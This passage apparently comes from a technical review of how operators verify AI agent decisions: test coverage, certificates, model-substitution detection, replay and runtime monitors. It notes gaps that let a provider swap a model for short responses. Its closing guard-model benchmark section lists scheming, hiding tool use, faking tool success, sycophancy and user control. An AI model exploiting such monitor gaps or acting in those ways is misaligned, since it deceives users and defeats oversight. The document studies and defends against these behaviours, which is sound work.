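Operators of language-model agents will find it hard to defend smoothness, the assumption that similar inputs give similar results. Adding one "not" can reverse the meaning of a letter, and the bank agent run by Tuan and Sanyal missed two sanctions matches because accents had been dropped. Fixing groups in advance is more practical, but every group still needs tests.

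All these guarantees, and the 3/n bound, assume that the new case comes from the same source as the test cases. Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, meaning that the old cases and the new one would be equally probable in any order. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) notes that the guarantees are lost when exchangeability fails.

Suppose the insurer's agent pays 4% of disputed claims wrongly and makes no mistakes on others. If 60 of 3,000 test claims were disputed, the agent would have about a 9% chance of passing every test, and its average failure rate on that mix of claims would be 0.08%. If claimants learned that disputes pay off and the share of disputed claims rose from 2% to 20%, the failure rate would rise to 0.8%, eight times the insurer's bound. Software that looks for unfamiliar inputs might miss the change, because each individual claim would resemble claims the insurer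 had tested. The separate 5% bound for disputed claims would still hold if the new disputes resembled the old ones.

### How much the tests reach

A test suite can also miss whole areas of an agent's work. Tuan and Sanyal ran a pilot to measure how many legal requirements a set of tests covers. They listed 25 requirements from the law and official guidance for each of five settings, such as US healthcare and Vietnamese banking. They used a language model to write 1,800 test scenarios in suites of 30, with four kinds of prompt, and used a model to judge which requirements each suite tested.

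| What the model received | Requirements tested, on average |
|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry only | 41% |
| Invented user types crossed with kinds of situation | 33.1% |
| Text excerpts on the industry and its rules | 45% |
| A full structured description of the industry and its rules | 48.3% |

Only one of these differences is statistically significant after accounting for the number of comparisons. Comparing one method with three others gives three chances of finding a difference by luck, so Tuan and Sanyal applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The structured description's advantage over invented user types had a corrected p-value of 0.0006, and it reappeared when two other models wrote the scenarios. Its advantages over the bare prompt and the text excerpts were not significant, with corrected p-values of 0.243 and 1.0.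 The pilot therefore doesn't show that the structure helps more than the same information in plain text.

Even the best method left more than half of the requirements untested. Larger suites would presumably cover more of them, since 30 scenarios are few for 25 requirements. But a scenario can also touch on a requirement without catching an agent that breaks it, so an agent can pass such a suite and still have many faults. The pilot included 25 faults planted in agents' instructions, such as a wrong legal threshold. When run, the suites written from the structured description caught only 40% of these faults, compared with 48% to 57% for the others, though the differences between the methods were not significant.

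The paper discloses some weaknesses in its evidence. The same person wrote the industry descriptions and the list of requirements, and in the main experiment one model wrote and judged the scenarios. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform.

Tuan and Sanyal propose recording test results in a "Trust Certificate", which contains the agent's limits, each scenario and its result, an overall verdict, the time and a cryptographic signature. The signature ties the certificate to specific versions of the agent's code, the model and the industry description, and a change to any of them voids it. An agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios is approved, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs human review, and the gate blocks any agent that scores lower. They call these thresholds illustrative, and no agent in the pilot reached 95%.

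An investigator could use such a certificate to match test results to versions. The verdict alone would be weak evidence about a single decision. An agent could fail 150 of the insurer's 3,000 tests and still get approval, even if the 150 included all 60 disputed claims, so the investigator would have to look at the individual results.

### Decisions that end in a validated rule

A certificate that lapses with every change is awkward for agents, because developers revise them constantly. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to control an agent's error rate through any number of revisions. Its main example is an agent that analyses drug studies and decides whether a test product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. The aim is that, among studies of products that are not equivalent,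 the agent declares equivalence in at most 5%.

Two common habits can cause developers to miss this target. The first is testing each revision at the same confidence level. If each bad revision has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 bad revisions passes is 64%. The second is reusing the same tests, which is risky because developers gradually fit the agent to them. When Sun and colleagues judged every revision on one stored set of drug studies, versions with error rates above 5% went into use in 4 of 20 runs. The insurer's 0.1% bound would be invalid for the same reason if its developers had reworded the agent's instructions until the agent made no errors on the 3,000 claims.

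The procedure freezes each revision and simulates new studies for it under many scenarios in which the products are not equivalent. The revision goes into use only if the upper bound on its error rate is at most 4.52% in every scenario. The allowed risk of approving a version above this limit shrinks with each revision (in proportion to 1/r² for revision r), so the total risk of ever approving one stays within 0.5%. With both limits in place, the error rate of each decision is at most 5%. In 20 runs of ten revisions each, no version with an error rate above 4.52% went into use. Without validation, error rates reached 9.8%.

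For a single decision, the most useful part is the requirement that every run of the agent end in either a validated rule's decision or a deferral to a person. A language model plans the work and chooses among permitted analyses, but fixed code calculates the result of each. The validators test a rule that declares equivalence whenever any permitted analysis would. The agent can't declare equivalence more often than this rule does, whichever analysis the model picks, so the rule's error rate is an upper limit on the agent's. The limit still holds if the model or prompt changes, as long as the permitted analyses stay the same.

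Testing each analysis separately would not be enough. Sun and colleagues examined two analyses with acceptable error rates of 5.04% and 4.86%. An analyst who turned to the second whenever the first failed to show equivalence had an error rate of 5.87%.

All this depends on the agent reaching the outcome the rule prescribes. Sun and colleagues simulated 300 studies and analysed each under three configurations, for a total of 900 cases. They first ran the agent's tools without the language model, and the results matched the rule in every case, including 88 in which the tools correctly withheld a decision. They ran the complete agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 directing the tools, on only 14 cases, and it matched the rule in all of them.

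By the 3/n rule, 900 clean checks put the rate of mismatch below about 0.3%, while 14 put it only below 19%. The comparison is rough, since the researchers chose most of the 14 because they were close calls. In one, the lower end of the interval was 79.985% and the limit was 80%. Close calls are good for finding small numerical errors but less good for finding an agent that skips a step or misreads a protocol, which are the mistakes that a language model adds to the tools.

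Sun and colleagues say they ran only 14 sessions because of cost. A full session took about five minutes and $1.50, so running the agent on all 500,000 studies of a single scenario would cost about $750,000. That is a good reason not to measure the error rate on every study, but a weaker reason for stopping at 14 sessions. Running 3,000 would cost about $4,500 and, if all of them matched, would lower the upper bound on the mismatch rate to 0.1%. Software can also enforce the restriction directly. In their second example, an agent that decides whether to launch features in a shopping app can decline a launch that the rule allows, but it can't launch anything that the rule doesn't allow.

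The guarantee covers only the scenarios that the validators simulated. In at least 666 of 690 other scenarios, the approved versions of the drug agent stayed within the 5% limit. In the few that exceeded it, the rate rose to as much as 5.8%, and volunteers had left a study for reasons related to their results. The guarantee also applies only to the average over the studies that a scenario could produce, so it doesn't show that any particular finding of equivalence is correct.

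The insurer could copy the design by having fixed code decide payments from the policy type, amount, dates and "disputed" flag, and sending every other case to a person. The agent could still write to a repairer, and that letter would remain untested, but the agent could not produce a payment that the rule forbids. The weak point is the input, as it was in the burst-pipe claim. The drug studies' measurements arrive in a data file, whereas the insurer's agent reads the date of damage from someone's letter and passes it to the code. The insurer would have to take the date from a source the agent can't alter, or test separately how often the agent misreads it.

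## Showing which system made the decision

The insurer's 0.1% bound on wrongful payments applies only to the system it tested. A customer may not notice when that system changes, because a provider can alter how it runs a model without changing the model's name. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists lower numerical precision, a compressed cache, trimmed weights and edited prompts among the common practices that can change a model's output.

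*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites the case of Kimi K2, an open model hosted by several companies. At some of them, its tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version. The paper also cites a bug in Anthropic's serving software that kept the most likely words from being chosen. The model answered some English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters, and nobody found the bug for weeks. A check of the weights would have missed it because it was in the serving software.

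### Recording each component

An operator can identify a file by its hash, a short code that software computes from the file's contents. If someone raises the payment limit in the agent's instructions from $5,000 to $50,000, the hash changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256. The insurer can hash each component on the day of the tests, hash it again whenever the agent starts, and record the result in the trace of every decision.

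| Component | What to record | What the operator can't record if a provider hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the files, including their number format | The hash, unless the provider publishes it |
| Instructions | Hash of the full text that reaches the model | Text that the provider adds |
| Tools | Hash of their descriptions and code | Code of tools that the provider runs |
| Permissions | Copy and hash of the access rights in force | Usually nothing |
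| Memory | Copy and hash at the time of the decision | Memory that the provider stores |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, cut-offs and random seed | Whether the provider applied them |
| Serving software | Version, hash of the program and type of processor | Almost all of it |

A model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so some systems hash them in pieces, then hash those hashes in groups, repeating until one remains, the root of a "Merkle tree". *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) identifies weights by this root, which anyone with an open model's published files can recompute.

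The operator also has to keep the files, because nobody can recover a file from its hash. Even a trivial edit changes the hash. Deleting a stray comma from the instructions would void a certificate like the one Tuan and Sanyal propose, although it probably wouldn't change the failure rate. After a mismatch, the insurer should have to repeat the tests or explain why the change doesn't matter.

Memory is harder to handle because an agent that learns from each claim never has the same memory twice. The insurer could restore the tested memory before every claim, which gives an exact match but discards what the agent has learned since testing. Otherwise, the insurer has to test the agent with many different memories and include what the memory may contain among the validated limits.

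### When a provider hosts the model

An operator that rents a model over the internet sends text and receives text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without the operator seeing it: using a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights with fewer bits, skipping layers, shortening the context, reducing the reasoning or returning a cached answer to a similar request. Resellers add more uncertainty. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), they route requests among dozens of deployments, and some acknowledge that these differ in precision.

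The operator can still test the service from outside. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color". A model that gives an unusual answer once tends to give it again, so a set of such answers is distinctive. Of the 96 services tested, 92 matched the advertised model. Of the other four, one was running a substituted model, one was consistent with a different reasoning setting, and two remained unexplained.

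Reduced precision can be harder to detect this way. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a generic text classifier perfectly separated a 4-bit version of Llama 3 70B from the original, but did about as well as guessing on the smaller 8B model.

Outside tests also show how the service behaves only at the time of the test. If the insurer tests it every morning and the answers stay the same, the provider probably hasn't permanently replaced the model. A single request between tests could still have gone to a different model.

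A provider could sign a receipt for each response, listing the model version and settings. Song objects that the receipt comes from the party whose cheating it is supposed to reveal. That objection is weaker when a claimant distrusts the insurer rather than the provider, because the receipt is then evidence from a second company, which can be held accountable for what it signed.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

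Rerunning a system on the same input and comparing the outputs can fail to show whether that system made the decision, because on most servers the output can differ even if nobody has changed anything. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model, always taking the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), and got 80 different outputs.

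The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 0.4, 100 and −100:

(0.4 + 100) − 100 = 100 − 100 = 0

0.4 + (100 − 100) = 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

In the first line, 100.4 rounds to 100 and the 0.4 is lost. If this sum is the model's score for "pay", and "refuse" scores 0.2, the model refuses with the first order and pays with the second. Real processors keep more digits, so the order rarely changes a word, but a long output has many words that could change.

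To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the processor splits long sums into parts that it adds in parallel. How it splits them depends on the size of the batch, so other customers' traffic can change the order of addition. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then again under normal traffic. The two outputs for each request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but they soon diverged after the first difference because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

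LLM-42 is a serving method that makes the output repeatable without giving up batches:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the usual way, in whatever batches the traffic produces.
2. The same model then recomputes those tokens in a pass of fixed size, so that each sum always follows the same order.
3. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, adds the next token from the second pass, and discards the rest. It also replaces its cached intermediate results with those of the second pass, so that old rounding differences don't affect later tokens.
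4. The user receives only tokens that have been through this check.

Gond and colleagues measured how much LLM-42 slowed a server handling 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needed repeatable output. The server ran within 3% of its normal speed. An earlier method, which does every sum in the same order regardless of batch size, slowed the whole server by 56%. When all of 4,096 requests needed repeatable output, LLM-42 recomputed between 0% and 11% of tokens, depending on the kind of text.

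They measured speed on only one small model. Their prototype also can't reuse cached work between the turns of a conversation. That would add a lot of computation for agents, which send their growing history back to the model at every step.

Karvonen and colleagues note that even processing designed to be repeatable gives identical results only if the model, software and device stay fixed. So to repeat a decision a year later, the insurer would need the old serving software and the same type of processor.

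### Comparing the output with a trusted run

Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small rounding differences and measures whether the output strays further than they would explain. It works as follows:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices.
2. The provider generates its response as usual. For each token, its software adds random noise to the model's score for every candidate and picks the highest total.
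3. The verifier puts the prompt and the finished response through a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the scores at every position, and the shared seed gives the same noise.
4. At each position, the verifier subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total. The difference is the divergence score, which is zero if both picked the same token. The verifier caps very large scores.
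5. The verifier averages the scores and compares the result with a threshold that it has set from runs known to be honest.

In symbols, if candidate i has score ℓᵢ and noise gᵢ, T is the temperature (which controls how random the choice is) and t is the provider's token, the divergence before the cap is:

δ = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T·gₜ)

Suppose T is 1 and the verifier's copy gives "pay" a score of 5.0 with noise of 0.1, and "refuse" a score of 4.6 with noise of 0.7. The totals are 5.1 and 5.3, so the verifier expects "refuse". If the provider returned "pay", the divergence is 0.2, which rounding might explain. A divergence of 3 would be much harder to explain. Both words would be plausible if the verifier didn't have the seed, but when it does, theyerifier and provider pick the same token more than 98% of the time.

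The main test was detecting 4-bit quantization, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the probability that a random sample from the altered system scores higher than a random sample from the unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Token-DiFR exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens.

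A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to each token. The provider compresses them into a short fingerprint and saves it during generation. The verifier computes its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. These are the results for detecting 4-bit quantization in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested:

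| Method | Tokens | AUC | AUC when at most 1% of honest samples raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 30 | 0.867 | 0.607 |
| Token-DiFR | 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 |
| Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 |
| Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Activation-DiFR | 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 |
| Activation-DiFR | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A command to pay a claim might contain only 30 tokens, so Token-DiFR would provide weak evidence about that command alone, though the agent's reasoning and letters could supply more text. Pooling many responses helps to find a lasting fault, but the result applies to the pool as a whole, so a provider that swapped the model for one short response among hundreds could escape notice.

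Activation-DiFR needs much less text, but it only works if the provider saved the fingerprints at the time. It also doesn't check how the words were chosen, so a dishonest provider could write any response, run it through the correct model and save valid fingerprints.

The verifier needs the weights and the complete prompt for either method. Token-DiFR also requires the seed and the sampling code, unless the model always takes the most likely token. For a closed model, only the provider or an auditor with access to the weights can make the comparison.

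In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the services that diverged from the reference used an older prompt template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The score can therefore detect changed instructions as well as changed weights, but it doesn't identify which of them changed.

### Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs

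Hardware attestation lets an outsider check what software a server loaded without receiving the model's weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works. The processor measures the software loaded at launch and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The outsider then compares the measurement with the expected value. The hardware also encrypts the server's memory so that the company running the machine can't read or alter the work in progress.

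On NVIDIA's B200 chips, this protection slowed well-configured systems by about 1% to 3%. It slowed standard serving software by 30% to 40%, mostly because of avoidable settings. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown but did not test whether the protection is secure. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's older H100 leaves its own memory and the direct links between chips unencrypted, gaps that the next generation fixes.

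Anyone who relies on attestation has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware and know what the measurement covers. If the weights are on a separate disk, the measured software has to check their hash when it loads them. The launch measurement can't include instructions or memory that arrive later, so the software has to record those for each request.

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an output without requiring trust in the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as a Merkle root. For each response, it then computes a proof that the committed model produced that output from the given input. A verifier can check the proof without having the weights, but generating the proof takes far more computation than running the model.

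*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an earlier proof system, zkLLM, to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving the much smaller GPT-2 Large on an ordinary processor took 526 seconds for 16 tokens of context. Solberg's Sable is much faster. It proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving still took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Song reports that Anthropic's FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server takes to read the same text.

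Six cents is affordable for a $4,800 payment. The larger difficulty is that Sable's proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, to avoid rounding differences. On a standard text collection, this version agreed with the original Qwen model on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. An insurer that wanted such proofs would therefore have to test and deploy the whole-number version. Sable also suits only models with public weights, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the weights.

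Song proposes to prove random parts of the original computation instead, which hides the weights and leaves the serving software unchanged. But with the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. This check may be enough to catch a provider that routinely uses a cheaper model, but it is poor protection for a single decision, which may depend on one word. A stricter threshold of 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

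For most operators today, attestation is more practical because it adds little overhead and covers the software they actually run. Proofs make sense when people won't rely on trust in a chip maker and the operator can test the exact version the proof covers.

### What a replay proves

An investigator with the right system and records can replay the decision. A successful replay shows that this system produces this output from the recorded input. Replaying the decision requires access to the model, which investigators don't always get.

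A short matching output is weak evidence of which system acted, because almost any competent model might answer "pay" to a routine claim. Karvonen and colleagues found that slightly misconfigured models often still produce more than 95% of the same tokens, so a long letter that matches word for word is better evidence. The investigator also needs to know how many attempts it took to get a match. If an operator without the original seed runs the agent 1,000 times and it makes the payment three times, the replay shows that the payment was possible but unusual.

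A match doesn't show that the recorded input was complete. Suppose the insurance agent's memory contained a note that the repairer was reliable, and the log omitted it. If the agent still pays when the decision is replayed without the note, the replay succeeds and nobody notices the omission. Solberg partly solves this by requiring the verifier to have the full text, including any system prompt that the provider adds. But the full text contains only what reached the model, so it would not include a second letter from the claimant that was still unread in the inbox.

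Someone could also edit the input and rerun the system to create a false record that replays perfectly. Replaying the record wouldn't reveal the edit, but a hash chain can make later edits visible.

A match also doesn't show that the situation was within the validated limits. The insurer could replay the disputed $4,800 claim and get the same letter and payment every time, even though its original tests contained no letter to a repairer. The replays would show what the agent does with that claim, which may help explain the loss, but not that the insurer had tested such claims beforehand.

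### Why an agent's surroundings often can't be replayed

An image classifier receives one scan and gives one answer, so storing the scan may be enough to repeat the decision. But an agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions. Repeating the insurance case with live tools would send the repairer another letter and could pay the claim again. The repairer might answer differently or not at all, and any websites the agent consulted may have changed.

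The insurer can instead have software return the stored result whenever the agent calls a tool. This works only while the agent makes the same calls as it did originally. If a rounding difference leads it to ask the repairer for photographs rather than an invoice, the record contains no reply to that request. An investigator can make one up, but the rest of the run is then a simulation.

To avoid this problem, the investigator can check each step separately, giving the model the recorded history up to that step and comparing only its next action with the recorded one. Token-DiFR does the same for individual tokens. Checking each step can show that every recorded action is consistent with the system, but not what would have happened if the agent had asked for photographs.

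The insurer can copy its own claims database at the time of a decision, but usually can't copy another company's inbox or software. If the repairer uses an AI agent to answer letters, replaying the exchange would also require that agent's weights, instructions, memory and settings. The order in which messages arrived could matter too, since an agent may act differently if it reads an invoice before a complaint rather than after it.

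A stored reply may also be false. Song states that the proofs do not cover whether results from external tools are true. The insurer's record could show that the repairer's invoice reached the agent and that the tested system responded by paying, but someone would have to inspect the house to find out whether the repair was genuine.

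## Checking whether the situation was one the system was tested for

The third part of the operator's claim is that the situation was inside the validated limits. Run-time monitors check this while the system is running. Some compare measurements with written conditions, such as an altitude range. Others score how much an input differs from earlier data, without a list of conditions. In a dispute, the operator will usually point out that the monitor raised no alarm. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the monitor detects cases that are outside the limits.

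### Monitoring the stated conditions

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports flight tests at the German Aerospace Center of a person detector like the one described earlier, in which a drone's camera feeds a neural network. A monitor checked whether the drone stayed inside a permitted area and within the same limits as before (20 to 50 metres, up to 10 metres per second, and tilts of up to 10 degrees).

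The drone flew the same route twelve times, and every flight except the first passed mannequins that look like people from the air. On some flights the researchers deliberately broke the limits by flying at 10, 15 or 80 metres, flying at 15 metres per second, or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The camera recorded 6,993 images, and the researchers labelled a random sample of 587 by hand.

Across all the labelled images, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. On the images taken inside the limits, it found 87%, and 96% of its detections were correct. The limits therefore do separate conditions where the network works well from those where it works badly, though it still missed 13% of the mannequins inside them. But the results pool the deliberate violations, most of which were large, so they don't show which limit matters most or whether performance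 drops just above 50 metres. The 587 images are also far from independent tests, because they show the same few mannequins along the same route.

The last flight shows what such a monitor can miss. The researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture, then flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down. The height, speed and camera angle were all within the written limits. A second monitor, meant to catch faults like this one, measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and amount of edges in each image. The first three hardly differed between blurred and normal images. The edge measure stayed at or below 0.01 on the blurred flight and at or above 0.1 on the other flights inside the limits, so a threshold between the two would have caught the blur. This result is encouraging, but it covers one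 fault on one flight, and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

Some conditions are hard to write down or measure at all. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, proposed learning the monitor from examples instead. Their monitor reads a sequence of observations and predicts whether the system is about to leave its domain. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, explains the method and tries a variation of it on a simulated car that has to avoid a parked one:

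1. Simulate many drives and record what the car could observe.
2. Label each short stretch of observations by whether the car broke its safety rule a fixed number of steps later.
3. Train a classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict the label.
4. Run the classifier in new simulations, collect the cases it got wrong, and train it again with those added.

In the simple scenarios, the car braked when the monitor raised an alarm and very rarely crashed. In the more complex ones, the monitor raised far more alarms than there were collisions to prevent. It is hard to say how many of these alarms were false, because the car brakes after an alarm and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, when an alarm stops a decision, an operator's logs don't show what the decision would have led to.

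"Domain" also has a different meaning here. A sequence of observations is inside the domain if the system stays safe for the next few steps, however the drive continues. This definition depends on predicted safety, whereas validated limits record what the operator tested. If the monitor raises no alarm, that suggests the car's observations resembled simulated ones that ended well, but it doesn't show that the operator tested the car in those conditions.

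### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

A monitor that checks written conditions covers only the parameters someone thought to list. The alternative is to score how similar each new input, taken as a whole, is to a reference set. Developers usually use the training data as the reference set, but an operator who wants evidence about validated limits should use the system's test cases.

A common score is the Mahalanobis distance. For an input described by a list of measurements x, it is the square root of:

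D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the list of each measurement's average in the reference set. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. The formula in effect divides by Σ, so a departure from the averages counts for more if it is rare in the reference set.

Suppose the insurer measures the amount of each claim and the number of documents in its file. In its tests, larger claims usually came with more documents, with a correlation of 0.8. One new claim is two standard deviations above average on both measurements. Another is two standard deviations above average in amount and two below in documents. Separate limits on each measurement would treat the two claims alike. The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first and 6.3 for the second, because large claims with few documents were rare in the tests.

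Torens and colleagues propose this distance for their four image properties. For richer inputs, developers usually apply it to a model's features, the numbers its last internal layer computes before the answer. If the model sorts inputs into classes, they measure the distance to the average of each class and use the smallest.

The insurer then has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. It could set aside 1,000 test claims that it did not use to calculate μ and Σ, sort their scores, and put the threshold just below the 50th highest. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of claims like those in the tests that raise an alarm, would then be about 5%. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but increases the miss rate, which is the share of claims unlike those in the tests that raise no alarm. If the insurer handles 50,000 claims a year, nearly all of them like those in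 the tests, a 5% false-alarm rate sends about 2,500 claims to staff unnecessarily. A 1% rate reduces that to about 500, but more unfamiliar claims go undetected.

The false alarm rate is easier to measure than the miss rate. The insurer has thousands of inside cases it can use to estimate false alarms. To estimate misses, it needs outside cases, and it can collect only the kinds that somebody has thought of.

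Choosing a threshold is harder for agents because a monitor may check every step. If an agent takes 12 steps and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of ordinary runs will raise at least one. To reduce that to 5%, the insurer would have to set a threshold that only about 0.4% of ordinary steps exceed, and the monitor would then miss more unfamiliar steps.

### What the scores measure

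A model learns features that help with its task, and these may not show whether an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base a general objection on this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped.

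The same could happen to the insurer. If it computed distances using the features of a model trained to sort claims into water, fire and theft, a dispute might hardly change the score, because disputes occur in all three classes.

Other detectors rely on the model's uncertainty, raising an alarm when it gives no answer a high probability. Li and colleagues object that this measures doubt about which answer is right, not about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A classifier may be unsure how to label a photograph of a dog and a ball even though its training set is full of such photographs, and it can be confident about an object it has never seen. Across 14 image classifiers, with thresholds set so that 95% of familiar images passed, detectors based on uncertainty missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence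 follows from another, they missed more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets.

Several fixes helped only in part:

- Combining distance and uncertainty did not consistently beat either one alone.
- An extra "none of these" class worked when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the outside examples used in training, and failed on others.
- Training a model to be unsure about outside examples cost it more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on altered versions of familiar images, such as noisy ones.
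- Larger models did better, but even with the largest, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar features could not fully separate the two.

The last result is the most serious because that classifier has an advantage no real detector has. If it can't separate the features, no score computed from them will.

A separate objection is that unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to detect. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it stops. They found that very good scores at detecting unfamiliar data can give a false impression of safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies this argument to aircraft that land by camera, noting that a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones. *Can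 we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data usually contain examples the model gets wrong.

Guérin and colleagues are right about preventing losses. An insurer wants an alarm whenever the agent is about to pay wrongly, whether or not the claim is unusual. But a monitor that predicts errors can't replace one that checks the limits, because the agent may correctly pay a claim that falls outside them. Li and colleagues' objection matters more to an operator trying to prove that the system was within its limits, because it concerns whether these scores can separate cases inside the limits from cases outside them at all.

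They do accept that an extra class can work if the outside cases share a common structure and the examples represent them well. Disputed claims might fit that description. The insurer could collect a few hundred, train a classifier to recognise them, and add "not disputed" to its written conditions. Each such classifier would cover only one known gap, and unknown gaps would remain.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) examines when detection is "probably approximately correct" learnable, which roughly means that with enough examples a method will very likely come close to the best possible result. The paper proves that no method can achieve this in some settings. It also finds that the conditions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which detection is learnable. Detection can fail, for example, when outside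 cases look exactly like inside ones, such as a claim with a perfect forgery of an ordinary invoice.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) respond to the pessimistic results by saying that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which one number of examples is enough for every problem of a given kind, from non-uniform learnability, in which the number can depend on the problem. Under the weaker, non-uniform definition, several of the negative results become positive. This helps the theory more than it helps an operator, who may not know which problem it has and therefore how many examples it needs.

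### Guard models and unfamiliar failures

Many operators of language models run a guard model, a second model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. Commercial guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar types of failure because they have already been trained on vast amounts of safety data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, excluding seven known types of failure. They call the benchmark MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution". "Distribution" refers to this restricted training set, since the underlying model's general training text may have included material similar to the excluded types.

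They tested each guard model alone and with detectors that score unfamiliarity. One detector uses the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal activations for a conversation and those for safe training conversations. Another uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. They added the detector's score to the guard model's, giving the detector's score the largest weight that did not make the combination worse than the guard model alone at catching familiar failures. In every case they set the threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations raised an alarm.

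These are the shares of conversations flagged, using guard models built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2:

| Conversations | Guard model alone | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
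| Using tools and hiding it from the user | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming (noticing a test and hiding harmful plans) | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Feng and colleagues report that both detectors together raise the average from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations as an eighth group. Over the seven unfamiliar types alone, the guard model caught 31% and the combination caught 39%. The gain also depended on the model. With the largest Gemma model, adding both detectors raised the seven-type average only from 32.9% to 33.3%, though Feng and colleagues suspect that they had not trained that model well. In the Qwen family, a guard model with 1.5 billion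 parameters and both detectors did slightly better than one with 32 billion parameters and no detector. Detectors can therefore improve a guard model with little extra compute, but the combination still misses most unsafe conversations of unfamiliar types.

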